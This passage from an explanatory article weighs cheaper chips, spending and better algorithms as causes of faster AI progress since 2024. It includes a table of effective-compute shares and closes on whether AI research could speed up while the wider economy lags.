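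Reasoning models also may not be the whole explanation. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that the faster trend in Epoch's index seems to begin in February or March 2024, months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, that September. Several non-reasoning models released in between fit the faster trend.

### Chips, spending or algorithms?

AI developers can improve their models by using more computing power or by using it better. Researchers combine the two in a measure called effective compute, which is the amount of computing used in training multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when training a model to the same ability takes half as much computing.

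The table combines the fivefold annual growth in training compute with the annual estimates of algorithmic progress collected by Cunningham and colleagues. Cheaper computing contributes a factor of 1.49 to the growth in training compute. Each source's share of the growth in effective compute is based on how many doublings it contributes.

| Estimated algorithmic progress per year | Cheaper computing | Spending, longer training and better use of chips | Better algorithms |
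|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 16% | 48% | 36% |
| 3-fold (initial training) | 15% | 45% | 41% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 14% | 42% | 44% |
| 10-fold (all stages) | 10% | 31% | 59% |

On these estimates, cheaper computing directly contributes 10 to 20% of the growth. The share for algorithms ranges from 20 to 59%, for several reasons. Some researchers count only initial training on large amounts of text, while others include later stages, such as training a model to reason. New methods also seem to save more computing in large models than in small ones, so experiments on small models can miss much of the gain. Since 2024, AI companies have published little about the computing used to train their models, so the data are poorest for the most important period.

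A new algorithm that saves computing only in very large models would have been of little use when nobody could afford to train one, so part of the gain credited to algorithms depends on more computing power. Companies also need chips to find better algorithms. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments and other work. The direct share of 10 to 20% therefore probably underestimates what AI would have lost without better chips.

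Hardware explains the speed-up of 2024 much less well than it explains the long-run growth. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points to Epoch's index. At 49% growth a year, cheaper computing provides 0.58 doublings, or 2.6 of the 15 points gained annually since April 2024. To explain the whole rise from 8 to 15 points a year, it would have had to provide 9.6 points, which would require price-performance to double almost four times as often. But the price-performance of newly sold AI chips improved by only 6% a year from the start of 2023 until mid-2024, and Blackwell chips arrived after the trend changed.

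The calculation is rough, because the rule of 4.5 points per doubling does not fit the earlier period well. A gain of 8 points a year would require effective compute to grow only 3.4-fold a year, less than training compute alone grew. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also calls reducing a model's abilities to a single number an oversimplification. But no plausible correction would make a 6% improvement in chips explain a near doubling of the pace of AI progress. New training methods are a more likely cause, although they required enough chips for models to make many attempts at each problem and write long answers.

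Faster AI progress can speed up other fields only if it also extends to work beyond mathematics and programming. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow abilities, which help AI improve its own training methods, and broad abilities, which increase economic output. Narrow abilities could accelerate alone if computers can check the results of experiments on algorithms but developers lack the data to train AI for most other jobs. AI research would then keep accelerating while growth in the wider economy barely changed.
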